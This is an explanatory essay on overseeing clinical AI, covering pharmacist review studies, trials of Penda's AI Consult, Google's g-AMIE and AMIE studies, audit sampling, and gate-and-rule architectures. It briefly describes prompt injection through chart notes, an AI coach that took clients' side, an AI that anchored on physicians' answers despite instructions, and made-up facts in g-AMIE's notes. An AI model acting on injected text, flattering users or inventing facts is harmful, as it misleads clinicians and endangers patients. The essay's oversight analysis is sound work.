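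Hospitals and insurers were testing the timing of review long before language models. *Pharmacist participation on physician rounds and adverse drug events* (Leape et al., 1999) studied a teaching hospital in Boston where a senior pharmacist joined rounds in a medical intensive care unit. The pharmacist stayed in the unit for the morning to answer questions and was on call for the rest of the day.

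Leape and colleagues looked for preventable injuries caused by prescribing errors in the records of randomly chosen patients, 75 from before a pharmacist joined rounds and 75 from after. The rate fell by two-thirds, from 10.4 to 3.5 per 1,000 patient-days. In a coronary care unit that did not get a pharmacist, it rose from 10.9 to 12.4. Physicians accepted 362 of the pharmacist's 366 recommendations about orders, whereas prescribers override most drug interaction alerts. One likely reason is that a pharmacist on rounds hears why the physician wants the drug and can drop an objection that doesn't apply.

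The hospital did not assign the pharmacist to a unit at random, so other changes in that unit between 1993 and 1995 may explain part of the fall. But studies elsewhere found similar results. Kucukarslan, Peters and Mlynarek (2003), in *Pharmacists on rounding teams reduce preventable adverse drug events*, studied general medicine wards, and *Study confirms importance of hands-on patient care* (2003) reports a 78 percent reduction there. Klopotowska, Kuiper and colleagues, in *On-ward participation of a hospital pharmacist in a Dutch intensive care unit*, also report fewer prescribing errors and less harm from them.

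Retrospective drug utilization review, by contrast, checks prescriptions after pharmacies have filled them. In 1990 Congress required every state Medicaid program to set it up. Each month, software screens pharmacy claims and flags "exceptions", such as two drugs that interact or a drug that conflicts with one of the patient's illnesses. A reviewer then decides which exceptions warrant a letter to the prescriber.

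In *The Ineffectiveness of Retrospective Drug Utilization Review*, Hennessy and Strom (2003) summarize their team's four-year study of six state programs covering about 63 million prescriptions a year. The rate of exceptions did not change significantly when the reviews began. Before the programs started, 22 percent of patients with an exception were hospitalized within 120 days, compared with 23 percent afterwards.

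The two programs differed in almost everything besides the timing of the advice, so their results don't establish that advice works only when it comes early.

| | Pharmacist on rounds | Retrospective review |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | One intensive care unit | Outpatients in six states |
| When the advice came | While physicians were deciding | After the pharmacy had filled the prescription |
| What the adviser knew | The patient and the physician's reasons | Insurance claims |
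| How the advice came | In person | Usually by letter |
| Study design | Before and after, with a control unit | Before and after, adjusted for earlier trends |
| Outcome | Preventable injuries found in records | Exceptions and hospital admissions |
| Result | 66 percent fewer | No measurable change |

The Medicaid programs also sent very few letters. The software found more than 600,000 exceptions a year, and each program sent between 761 and 3,236 alerts. If all six programs had sent 3,236, only about 3 percent of exceptions would have led to a letter. The overall admission rate could hardly have changed even if every letter had worked. But Hennessy and Strom also looked separately at the five criteria that produced the most alerts and found no effect there either, which is some evidence, though not conclusive, that the letters themselves were ineffective.

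Drug interaction alerts are another reason to doubt that timing explains everything. They appear before the order goes through, yet the trials that Holbrook and colleagues reviewed could not establish that they help patients. Advice must come early to help the patient at hand, but knowing the patient and being in the room probably contributed as much to the Boston pharmacist's success as timing did. None of these studies isolated timing, which would require giving prescribers the same advice from the same pharmacist, at random either before they sign the order or a few days later.

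Hennessy and Strom advised policymakers to consider dropping the requirement, but Medicaid kept it. *Comparing the Medicaid Retrospective Drug Utilization Review Program Cost Savings Methods* describes a program that still has two phases, one before dispensing and one after. States must report the program's savings each year, although the federal government provides no common method for calculating them.

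### A second opinion while the patient is in the room

Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for about three years and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. In the first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, they had to click a button to get a language model's advice. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found that use rose from 4 to 47 percent of visits over eight months, but that clinicians often skipped the tool when a case looked familiar. They warn that clinicians won't ask for advice when they are overconfident, which is a serious flaw in a safety check because they don't know when they are wrong.

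Clinicians who did ask the AI often left their notes unchanged. The Kenyan review of 1,469 visits, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), covered this first version. It found that 62 percent of notes stayed the same after the AI's advice, while more than half of the harmful recommendations ended up in the notes. The reviewing physicians had safety concerns about the clinician's original notes in 547 visits, half of them involving an unsuitable medicine, and the risk disappeared in only 118 of those visits. Clinicians seem to have taken up harmful advice more readily than they fixed their own errors, though the two rates aren't strictly comparable, because some of the harmful advice may have matched what the clinician already planned.

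Penda's second version, introduced in January 2025, runs without the clinician having to request it. Whenever a clinician moves on from an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the record software sends the notes so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a color, a reason for it and a suggested action. A green check mark means no concerns. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician can still leave the plan unchanged.

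NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes how Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. She got a yellow alert about his fast heart rate, with a recommendation to check his heart. She listened, heard a murmur and sent him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. A reviewer reading the notes a week later could not have listened for a murmur, even if they could have noticed the fast heart rate.

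### What the randomized trial found

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a trial of the second version of AI Consult. The trial tested whether patients in general do better, which one family's story can't show. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51). These clinicians saw 9,691 patients in the trial between April and July 2025. Research assistants who didn't know which group a patient was in phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after their visits.

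The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as treatment failure, without knowing which group each case belonged to.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 favors the AI, whereas the raw percentages favor care without it, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. The busiest clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and only 401 to the other. If treatment fails more often at a clinic like that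 for reasons unrelated to the AI, the raw comparison is biased against the AI. NPR's figure of 23 percent fewer treatment failures comes from the adjusted odds, not from a count of patients.

Either way, the difference was not statistically significant. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The investigators designed the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2 percent to 1 percent, and an effect that large now looks unlikely. A smaller benefit remains possible, but Bilal Mateen, one of the investigators, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Most people who visit a primary care clinic with a cough or fever get better whatever the clinician does.

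When the panel rated the notes from 2,000 visits, the odds of a better-rated treatment plan were 71 percent higher with AI Consult (95 percent confidence interval 25 to 134 percent). But the raters could judge only what clinicians wrote down, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make the same care look better. The investigators also checked some prescribing directly. Among patients with a fever, clinicians correctly gave or withheld antibiotics in 42 percent of cases with AI Consult and 46 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clinicians with AI Consult were also no more likely to start treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure.

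Six patients died and 27 were hospitalized during the trial. Independent reviewers linked none of these events to the AI, although a trial of this size could miss a rare harm.

The most revealing results concern the red alerts. The panel examined 1,000 of them, along with what the clinician did next.

| Question | Panel's judgment | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Was the AI's advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely or mostly | 918 |
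| | Neutral | 40 |
| | Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 |
| Did the clinician follow it? | Fully | 195 |
| | Partly | 573 |
| | No | 232 |
| Was the clinician's response justified? | Yes | 284 |
| | No | 716 |

At least 634 of the 716 unjustified responses were to advice the panel had rated safe. In most of these cases the clinician presumably ignored good advice or acted on only part of it, which is the opposite of automation bias. Following a red alert often means more work, such as another test or a longer history, and Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour. Timely advice on a screen the clinician has to look at can therefore still have little effect.

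OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help but had no part in running the trial. Two of the investigators hold stock options in Penda. GPT-4o is well behind current models, which might give better advice. But the panel already considered 92 percent of the red-alert advice sound, so better advice alone probably wouldn't fix the main problem.

### Whether the physician should see the AI's answer first

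A physician can assess a case before or after seeing an AI's assessment. Everett and colleagues tested both orders in their trial of 70 physicians. One group read the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. The other group answered first, pasted the case and their answers into the system, and then read the AI's analysis and kept or revised their answers.

The two groups' overall scores did not clearly differ. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Physicians who answered first scored 14.9 points higher on these items after they read the AI's analysis. Their scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

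These results favor showing the AI's answer first, but only if the AI is usually right. The AI was usually right in this trial, so physicians who relied on it did well. Everett and colleagues planted no errors and did not compare the two orders in cases where the AI was wrong, which is the more important comparison for safety. A physician who has already written down an answer can defend it when the AI suggests a worse one, but may also defend a wrong answer against good advice.

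The order affected the AI too. Everett and colleagues examined a sample of 58 cases. The AI's own list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 3 percent of cases when the AI went first and in 48 percent when it had seen the physician's answers, despite instructions to disregard them. An AI that has read the physician's diagnoses therefore doesn't give an independent second opinion, and it may agree with the physician's mistakes.

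A fairly simple remedy is for the software to give the AI the case without the physician's answer, store the result, and display it only after the physician has committed to a view. This keeps the two opinions separate and records what the physician would have done alone, which a hospital needs to know to judge whether the AI helps. Cases took about a minute longer on average when physicians went first (688 seconds against 631), although that difference could be due to chance. An extra minute is easier to justify when deciding whether to start an anticoagulant than when treating a sore throat.

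AI Consult can't be independent in this way because its job is to criticize the clinician's draft. It reads the proposed diagnosis before it judges the treatment, so it may accept a wrong diagnosis and check only whether the treatment fits that diagnosis.

### Clinicians who design and clinicians who test

The same distinction applies to building software. A clinician's judgment is embedded in development if the team hears it while they can still change what the product does. Clinicians who test a finished product can report that its alerts come at the wrong moment, but fixing this may then require rebuilding the product.

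Penda's experience shows the limits of testing alone. After launching the first version, its quality team audited 100 randomly chosen cases. Of the 99 they could score, they rated 85 good or outstanding and none unsafe. The later review by Agweyu and colleagues found actively harmful advice in 7.8 percent of visits. At that rate, the audit should have found about eight such cases. Chance is unlikely to explain why it found none, so the two groups probably had different standards for what counts as harmful. The audit also included only visits in which someone had clicked the button, so it could not detect errors in the other visits.

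For the second version, the quality team wrote the specifications before the engineers started. Korom and colleagues describe several decisions that needed clinical judgment. Missing vital signs would trigger a red alert because diagnosis depends so heavily on them. Gaps in the patient's history also triggered red alerts at first, but these alerts were so frequent that the team relaxed the threshold. The missing details were reasonable to ask for, but Penda's clinicians would have had to change how they took notes too much to record them all.

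Setting a threshold like this is a clinical decision that applies to every later patient, so whoever sets it has more influence over care than someone who approves cases one at a time. Clinicians are well placed to set it because they know which alerts their colleagues will tolerate, but for the same reason they may set it too high. It would be sensible to have someone from outside the clinic check how many serious errors fall just below the threshold.

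Other problems appeared only when clinicians used the tool with patients. The team followed clinicians at every clinic and found that the model had slowed down because so many requests arrived at once. Engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some clinicians also had a habit of writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so a tool built to advise them during the visit was reviewing their decisions afterwards. Managers had to coach them to write notes as they went.

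Penda gave the second version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics from January to April 2025. For the other half, the AI checked the notes the same way, but the software hid the results. The team then compared the two groups' "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which at least one part of the notes was still red when last checked. At first the rate was 35 to 40 percent in both groups, so showing clinicians the alerts had made almost no difference.

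The managers then had respected colleagues explain the tool, coached individuals and showed clinicians how their left-in-red rates compared with those of their peers. The rate fell to 20 percent among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40 percent among the rest. Physicians who didn't know which group each visit came from rated a sample of visits. In the period with coaching, they found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the AI group. In the month before coaching, the difference in treatment errors was 4 percent and could have been due to chance.

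These are relative reductions. The reported figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57 to 49 percent, so even with the tool, nearly half of the treatment plans had a meaningful error in the raters' view. Pairs of raters often disagreed about whether there was an error. OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyze it.

Ranking clinicians by their left-in-red rate, like judging them by their override rate, rewards agreement with the AI even when the AI is wrong. In the later trial, about 4 percent of red alerts came with unsafe or inappropriate advice. A clinician can also sometimes clear a red alert by adding a sentence to the notes without changing the treatment.

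### What review afterwards can find

Some faults are visible only to someone who reads many cases together, usually after the event. Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with therapists, offers an AI coach for use between sessions. The coach is instructed not to diagnose or recommend medicines. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company oversaw 352,649 of the coach's conversations over about ten months.

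A second language model checks each conversation for danger as it happens. If it detects a serious risk, the software pauses the coach, displays a crisis line and notifies the therapist. Another model scores every conversation for qualities such as safety and empathy. Psychologists and social workers then read a selection. They prioritize safety events, oversample low-scoring and unusually long conversations, and include a random sample of those that raised no concern.

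These reviewers noticed that the software was unnecessarily sending people with panic symptoms to crisis services, and the company adjusted the threshold. They also found that the coach tended to take the client's side in quarrels. This could pass for kindness in a single conversation, but the reviewers recognized it as a pattern. The team traced it partly to the coach's memory, because the more of the client's account the model could draw on, the more it adopted the client's view, so the company shortened the memory. Scult and colleagues say later evaluations confirmed that both changes worked, but they give no figures. Three of the five work for Grow Therapy, and the other two advise it or collaborate with it.

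The random sample matters because automatic scores can miss most of the problems even when they help direct reviewers' attention. Reviewers confirmed problems in flagged conversations about four times as often as in unflagged ones. But suppose the model flags 100 of every 1,000 conversations, and reviewers would find a problem in 20 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. The flagged group then contains 20 problems and the unflagged group 45. A company that read only the flagged conversations would miss those 45 and have no way of knowing that it had.

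Scult and colleagues argue that having a clinician approve every message is unworkable at this scale, and that people are bad at watching for rare errors. The second point is well supported, but the main obstacle to approving every message is delay, not volume. Ten months of conversations comes to about 1,160 a day, which a dozen people working full time could read at five minutes each. But a client who writes at two in the morning would have to wait for a clinician to approve each reply. A patient who needs a routine refill can usually wait a few hours, so the case against approving every message doesn't apply directly to prescriptions.

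Sampling can also miss an error. If a share p of renewals contains a certain error, the chance that a random sample of n renewals includes at least one renewal with that error is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of renewals with the error | Sample of 100 | Sample of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | Almost certain |
| 1% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 0.2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.02% | 2% | 18% |

A monthly sample of 100 records will quickly expose a common fault, such as a system that ignores weight when it doses apixaban. It will probably miss an error that affects one patient in 5,000, even if that error is fatal. The reviewer also has to recognize the mistake, and a single example can look like a one-off slip. For rare and dangerous errors, searching all the records for the specific combination of circumstances makes more sense than sampling at random.

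The follow-up to a review matters as much as its findings. A physician who received a Medicaid letter was asked to reconsider one patient, and other patients benefited only if the physician remembered the lesson. Grow Therapy changed the software, so each correction applied to every later conversation. Reviewing afterwards may therefore be more useful for AI than it was for physicians, but a bad correction also affects every later conversation. Raising a threshold to spare people with panic symptoms could make the software miss a real emergency, so the new version needs testing before release.

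If an audit showed that an AI system had recommended naproxen to forty patients on anticoagulants, the hospital would have to phone those patients, since some would still be taking the tablets. It would also have to make the software block similar orders before anyone signed them.

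## Building oversight into the architecture

Software can make review unavoidable by giving an order no route to the pharmacy until a clinician has dealt with it.

Health records already do this for some prescriptions. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* distinguishes a soft stop, which usually requires only an acknowledgment, from a hard stop, which blocks the order unless the prescriber takes further action, such as consulting a pharmacist. When North Carolina limited opioid prescriptions by law, many health care organizations there changed their record software. In *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, one administrator says prescribers "cannot prescribe for more than that".

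An AI system needs a further separation, between the model that proposes actions and the ordinary code that decides which of them can take effect. *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (2026) describes such a design for agents that connect to medical devices, in which the language model can only make proposals from a fixed vocabulary. The developers had no physical device or clinical network to test it on, so they have shown that the separation is feasible but not that it makes care safer. A simple equivalent for prescribing is to let the AI's account in the health record write drafts but not send orders.

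### Seven parts, from missing data to the off switch

**Required data.** The software first checks that it has the facts needed for the decision, and makes no recommendation until it does. For an oral NSAID, these would include weight, a recent creatinine result, allergy status, and a medicine list confirmed with the patient. Each entry needs an expiry date so that the software doesn't accept a months-old creatinine result as current.

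A hurried clinician can get around a required field by typing "none". The form should accept "not known" and send the case to someone who can find out, so an honest answer is as quick as a guess. The list of required fields also has to be short. Penda had to relax its alerts about gaps in patients' histories because they fired so often.

**Safety rules.** Fixed rules then compare the record with limits that pharmacists have approved. They should run before the model writes anything, to exclude unsuitable drugs, and again on the finished draft, because drafts sometimes include a drug that the record rules out. *The Missing Layer* (2026) gives a sample specification for an AI that advises on doses, in which the software blocks any recommendation that conflicts with the patient's allergies or current medicines and puts the case in a high-priority queue.

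The specification requires this check to work even when a note in the chart contains text that looks like an instruction to the AI. A language model receives notes and instructions as the same kind of text, so a stray or malicious sentence could change its answer. Such a sentence can't affect a rule that uses only coded entries. However, the sample rule is incomplete because it doesn't check the patient's kidney function or other illnesses.

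A hard stop that nobody can override is also dangerous. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites an alert close to a hard stop that caused clinically important delays in treatment. A hard stop needs a fast override, such as an on-call pharmacist who can release the order.

In its draft, the language model now fills in separate fields for the drug and dose, the reason, the record entries it used, the source for each claim, and any information it could not find. If the field for missing information is empty, that is a warning sign, because hardly any patient's record is complete.

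Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, argue for giving the model a short, current summary without duplicates or outdated entries instead of the whole record, because old details can distract the model from a recent change. But someone may judge a stomach ulcer from thirty years ago outdated and leave it out, even though it makes naproxen riskier.

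**Escalation conditions** pick out the cases that need more than a routine review, such as those with conflicting warnings, a recent illness or a medicine that a specialist started. Fixed code should apply these conditions. The model can escalate other cases but should have no way to cancel an escalation.

Zabolotnii and colleagues would place several models between the rules and the physician. A cheap model sorts the cases, a better one screens them, and the best one judges the doubtful ones, so the physician sees fewer false alarms. But each stage can miss a real problem. If three successive models each forward 95 percent of the dangerous cases they receive, only about 86 percent of the dangerous cases reach the physician.

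**The approval gate.** An experiment on AI systems suggests that a clinician at the approval gate needs more than "approve" and "reject" buttons. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems 300 cases in stages, as the facts would have emerged in care. They identified where a system made its first serious error and had it continue from there, after either a bare rejection or a correction that stated the problem, the right action and the reason.

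Physicians rated 150 of these errors. The correction fixed 73.6 percent of them, and rejection alone fixed 24.8 percent. But new and potentially unsafe elements appeared after 30.2 percent of the corrections and 19.7 percent of the rejections. Many of the systems were small open models, so the best current ones may recover better. Still, a gate should prompt the physician for a reason, rerun the safety rules on the new draft, and show the physician the whole draft, not just the changed line.

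The software can add entries to the **audit log**, but nobody can change them. For each order, the log stores the patient data, the versions of the model and rules, the draft, any blocks, what the physician saw and did, and the time. It can't show whether the physician gave the order any thought. The hospital mainly needs the log after a mistake, to find everyone else who received the same advice.

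**Monitoring.** The hospital decides in advance what would lead it to restrict or suspend the AI system, such as repeated overrides for one drug, worse results in one group of patients, or a single serious injury. Restriction is often better than suspension. For example, the software could stop drafting orders for patients on anticoagulants but continue for everyone else. A named person has to be able to restrict or suspend the system at short notice, and the clinic needs enough staff to prescribe without it that day.

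### The naproxen order, part by part

Suppose the hospital whose AI suggested naproxen for the woman with the sore knee had all seven parts in place. Nobody has confirmed her medicine list for months, so the software makes no recommendation until a nurse phones her. The nurse learns that she takes only her prescriptions, and a new blood test again shows a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL. Collecting this data delays the order but does not stop it.

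The safety rules stop the order. It passes the rule for contraindicated drugs and narrowly passes the one for kidney function, but it fails a rule this hospital wrote itself, which bars the AI from proposing an oral NSAID for anyone on an anticoagulant. A physician can still order one, but has to start the order and record a reason. If the hospital had copied only the label's outright bans into its software, a later part of the system would have had to catch the error.

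The model then drafts the alternatives (exercise, diclofenac gel and acetaminophen) and lists knee swelling as unknown. New joint pain in a patient on an anticoagulant meets an escalation condition, so the case goes to a physician who can examine her instead of to the ordinary review queue. The physician finds no swelling, asks the patient what she wants to be able to do, and authorizes exercise and the gel. The blocked order stays in the log, and the monthly report shows how often the AI has proposed NSAIDs for patients like her.

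Any of these parts could fail.

| Part | A way it could fail | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Required data | Another clinic prescribed the apixaban, and the nurse doesn't ask about it | The rules find no interaction, and neither the model nor the physician sees an anticoagulant |
| Safety rules | Someone switched off the interaction rule to reduce alerts | The model or the physician has to notice the danger |
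| Draft | The model leaves out her heart failure | The rule still blocks naproxen, but the physician compares the alternatives without a key fact |
| Escalation | No condition covers joint pain on an anticoagulant | The gel goes to the routine queue, and nobody examines the knee |
| Approval gate | The physician approves a batch of orders unread | The rule has already blocked naproxen, but a bad alternative would go through |
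| Audit log | The software keeps only the final order | She is safe, but the hospital can't trace other patients who received the same advice |
| Monitoring | Nobody reads the reports | The AI keeps proposing NSAIDs, and one rule stands between them and the next patient |

A gap in the required data does the most damage because it disables the later parts too. Suppose the rules, the model and the physician each miss one dangerous order in ten. If their misses were independent, only one in 1,000 would get past all three. But all three depend on the same medicine list, so if it omits a patient's apixaban, they will probably all miss the danger.

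The one remaining clue would be that a 76-year-old with atrial fibrillation, diabetes and high blood pressure would normally take an anticoagulant. A careful physician or a good model might flag its absence. Pharmacy data from outside the hospital would be a more dependable safeguard than checking the same record again.

### g-AMIE and its physician reviewers

In July 2025, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues at Google tested an approval gate of this kind in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. They adapted the company's AMIE system to interview the patient but leave all individual advice, including any diagnosis or plan tailored to the person, to a physician.

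The adapted system, g-AMIE, has three AI agents. The dialogue agent asks about the complaint and the patient's history, forms a list of possible diagnoses, asks more questions to tell them apart, and finishes with a summary that the patient can correct. The guardrail agent checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any reply that contains advice, up to three times. After the conversation, the note-writing agent turns the transcript into a standard clinical note with the patient's account, any measurements, the likely diagnoses and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient.

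The team designed the review screen with 10 outpatient physicians, who sketched their ideas in one-hour sessions. They asked for the familiar note format, the full transcript and the ability to edit the note. The resulting "clinician cockpit" puts the transcript beside the note and the draft message. The physician either sends the message, with or without edits, or asks for a follow-up consultation.

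In the test, actors played the patients in 60 written scenarios. Each scenario ran three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, all barred from giving advice. Experienced physicians then reviewed each case without knowing who had conducted the interview, and a separate panel of physicians graded the results.

g-AMIE's consultations were free of individual medical advice in 90 percent of scenarios. The figure was 92 percent for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 72 percent for the physicians. Only one person rated each conversation, and the boundary is hard to draw. When three people labeled earlier AMIE conversations for advice, they agreed on 80 percent of the turns.

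An AI grader found g-AMIE's top diagnosis correct in 82 percent of scenarios, compared with 53 percent for the physicians and 63 percent for the other clinicians. Both groups had to type and had no practice in withholding advice, so these scores don't reliably show how well they usually diagnose.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40 percent less physician time than a full consultation. The consultation times came from an earlier study in which physicians also typed, so the time saved in an ordinary clinic could be quite different. The reviewers also found editing the long notes mentally tiring.

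The reviewing physicians' edits to g-AMIE's notes improved its diagnoses in four of 60 scenarios, made them worse in 13, and made them neither better nor worse in the other 43. When reviewers edited human clinicians' notes, they improved the diagnoses in 10 to 12 of the 60 scenarios. The graders also judged that the physician had not edited the message to the patient appropriately in 43.3 percent of g-AMIE's scenarios.

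Some of this decline may be an artifact, because good diagnoses have more room to get worse than to get better. Many edits shortened the notes, often by cutting the reasoning behind the diagnoses, and the graders may have marked this down even though it would not have harmed any patient. The reviewers also had no training in the task. A diagnostic score covers only part of the reviewers' work. They consistently corrected facts that g-AMIE had made up and tended to improve its follow-up plans, but they also tended to make its choice of tests worse.

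The design of the gate probably matters more. The reviewers had a transcript and two options, and they couldn't ask the patient anything. In interviews afterwards, they said they wanted to phone the patient, schedule tests and arrange emergency care from the screen. A reviewer who can't do these things mostly offers a second opinion on the AI's reasoning, which was already the AI's strength in this study. The gate ensured that a physician authorized every message but gave them little chance to add facts the AI lacked.

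### AMIE with real patients

Researchers have since tested AMIE with real patients instead of actors. For *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) recruited adults with urgent care appointments at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred of them completed a typed conversation with AMIE up to five days before the appointment. Unlike g-AMIE, this version gave patients possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. Each patient's clinician received the transcript and a summary and made all the decisions.

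One of seven physicians watched each conversation live by screen sharing, with instructions to stop it in any of four situations: an immediate risk of harm to the patient or someone else, serious distress caused by the AI, potential clinical harm, or a request from the patient. Afterward, the physician talked to the patient and corrected any errors. This supervising role is called being "on the loop", as distinct from the "in the loop" role of the clinician at the appointment.

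The supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations, but they made remarks to patients three times. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

This is encouraging, but zero stops in 100 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.6 percent. The patients were also fairly low-risk, because clinic staff had already screened out emergencies and the study excluded patients who were pregnant or had mental health complaints. Patients knew a physician was watching, which may have changed how they used the chatbot.

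AMIE had listed the eventual diagnosis for 90 percent of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, and ranked it first for 56 percent. Physicians who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans about as highly overall as the clinicians', with no significant difference in safety, but considered the clinicians' plans more practical and better value for money. The clinicians had the advantage of seeing the health record, talking to or examining the patient, and reading AMIE's transcript. Neither patients nor clinicians saw AMIE's treatment plans, so the study doesn't show what would happen if a physician had to approve them.

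The study also shows how easily people skip a review that the software doesn't require. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians reported that they hadn't had a chance to look at the transcript or summary before the visit. Staff had to email clinicians this material because AMIE wasn't connected to the health record.

Live supervision was a reasonable precaution for a first study, but having a physician watch every chat from start to finish saves no time. A larger test may show whether less supervision is enough. Schaekermann and Chen (2026), in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, announced a trial with Included Health, an American health care provider, that will compare the AI with standard practice. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes that trial as ongoing.

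### Clinical Harness and staged autonomy

Two proposals from 2026 go further than g-AMIE's single gate. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a layer of software between a hospital's AI models and its patients. Before a model can run, the hospital registers it as a "skill" with a card that lists its intended patients, the data it needs, when not to use it, the evidence for it, and who must review its output.

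The harness has four layers. Guardrails check each request and block those with missing data or outside the skill's limits. A registry stores the cards. An orchestration layer moves the case along a fixed map of permitted steps, so the AI can't depart from it, and can send the case to a clinician if two skills give conflicting results. The last layer keeps a log and can restrict or suspend a skill after repeated overrides or a safety event.

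Xu and colleagues use osteoporosis as an example and describe nine skills, from reading CT scans to supporting rehabilitation. The skill that suggests treatments takes kidney function as an input and runs strict checks for allergies and contraindications. It can't place an order or adjust a dose.

Nobody has tested the harness. The article contains no data or code, and Xu and colleagues present the nine skills as a specification rather than working products. They also concede that the harness can't make an unvalidated model safe.

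Their plan for testing it includes a useful step they call silent deployment. The software runs on real cases without affecting care, while the hospital records which data were missing, which guardrails would have fired and how often the AI disagreed with clinicians. Before any patient depends on a drug-interaction rule, a hospital could discover that its medicine lists are too incomplete for the rule to work.

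The other proposal, staged autonomy, from Zabolotnii and colleagues, expands what an AI system may do in steps. At first, the system only flags problems. Once it has proved reliable, it may draft recommendations for people to review. It may take limited actions in defined tasks, still under supervision, only after there is convincing evidence that it behaves safely. A prescription renewal system might start by flagging patients with overdue kidney tests, then draft renewals, and eventually renew lisinopril by itself when the tests are recent and stable.

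This framework is also untested. Zabolotnii and colleagues list measures for deciding when a system is ready, including average review time and the share of outputs that reviewers change, but leave the thresholds to later research.

If a system is given more autonomy when reviewers rarely change its drafts, reviewers who approve everything unread will promote it fastest. Results on planted errors, and independent checks of drafts that reviewers accepted, would be better grounds for promotion. Autonomy should also be a permission that the hospital can revoke, as Xu and colleagues treat it.

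### Matching the review to the risk

Safeguards like these take clinicians' time, so a hospital has to choose which decisions to review most closely. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* finds that existing governance frameworks don't clearly define how oversight should change as AI systems become more autonomous. Clinicians in several specialties have started to propose answers.

In *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models*, Devanand, Verghese and colleagues (2026) sort intensive care tasks by how much harm an error could do, whether it is reversible, and how much clinical judgment the task needs. Drafting a discharge summary is in the lowest-risk tier, summarizing a case for the ward round is in the middle tier, and drug dosing is in the highest-risk tier, where they consider language models unsuitable outside research and controlled pilots.

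*Designing and evaluating large language model-enabled clinical decision support for heart failure* allows software to do more. It could flag a missing follow-up appointment by itself and suggest an overdue kidney test for a clinician to confirm. It could also help with starting or adjusting a medicine, provided a human stays in the loop. The two frameworks disagree partly because their settings differ, since a wrong dose in intensive care can kill within minutes. Both rest on expert judgment, and neither has trial evidence that its tiers make patients safer.

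The heart failure framework also adjusts the risk to the patient's condition. Scheduling a follow-up visit is usually a low-risk task, but not if the patient's creatinine is rising. For the woman with the sore knee, a scheme that combined these ideas might look like this:

| Action | Possible harm | Can anyone undo it? | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remind her about a kidney test | Minimal | Yes | None, but the log records it |
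| Renew lisinopril when tests are recent and nothing has changed | Small | Usually, if someone notices soon | Quick confirmation, or a check of a random sample |
| Renew lisinopril after a bad stomach infection | Kidney injury | Partly | A physician, after new blood tests |
| Start diclofenac gel | Small to moderate | Usually, by stopping it | A physician, after an examination |
| Start naproxen | Serious bleeding | Often not | Blocked unless a physician starts the order |
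| Stop apixaban | Stroke | Often not | A physician, after talking to her |

The same medicine appears twice because its name alone doesn't determine the risk. For the actions in the lower rows, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, an October 2026 review, would place the human check before the action rather than at the end as a formality.

Each extra order that physicians must review takes time from the others, so a full approval gate on everything would be simpler but may be less safe than it seems. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language model applications, warns that overloaded reviewers end up giving only a ceremonial sign-off.

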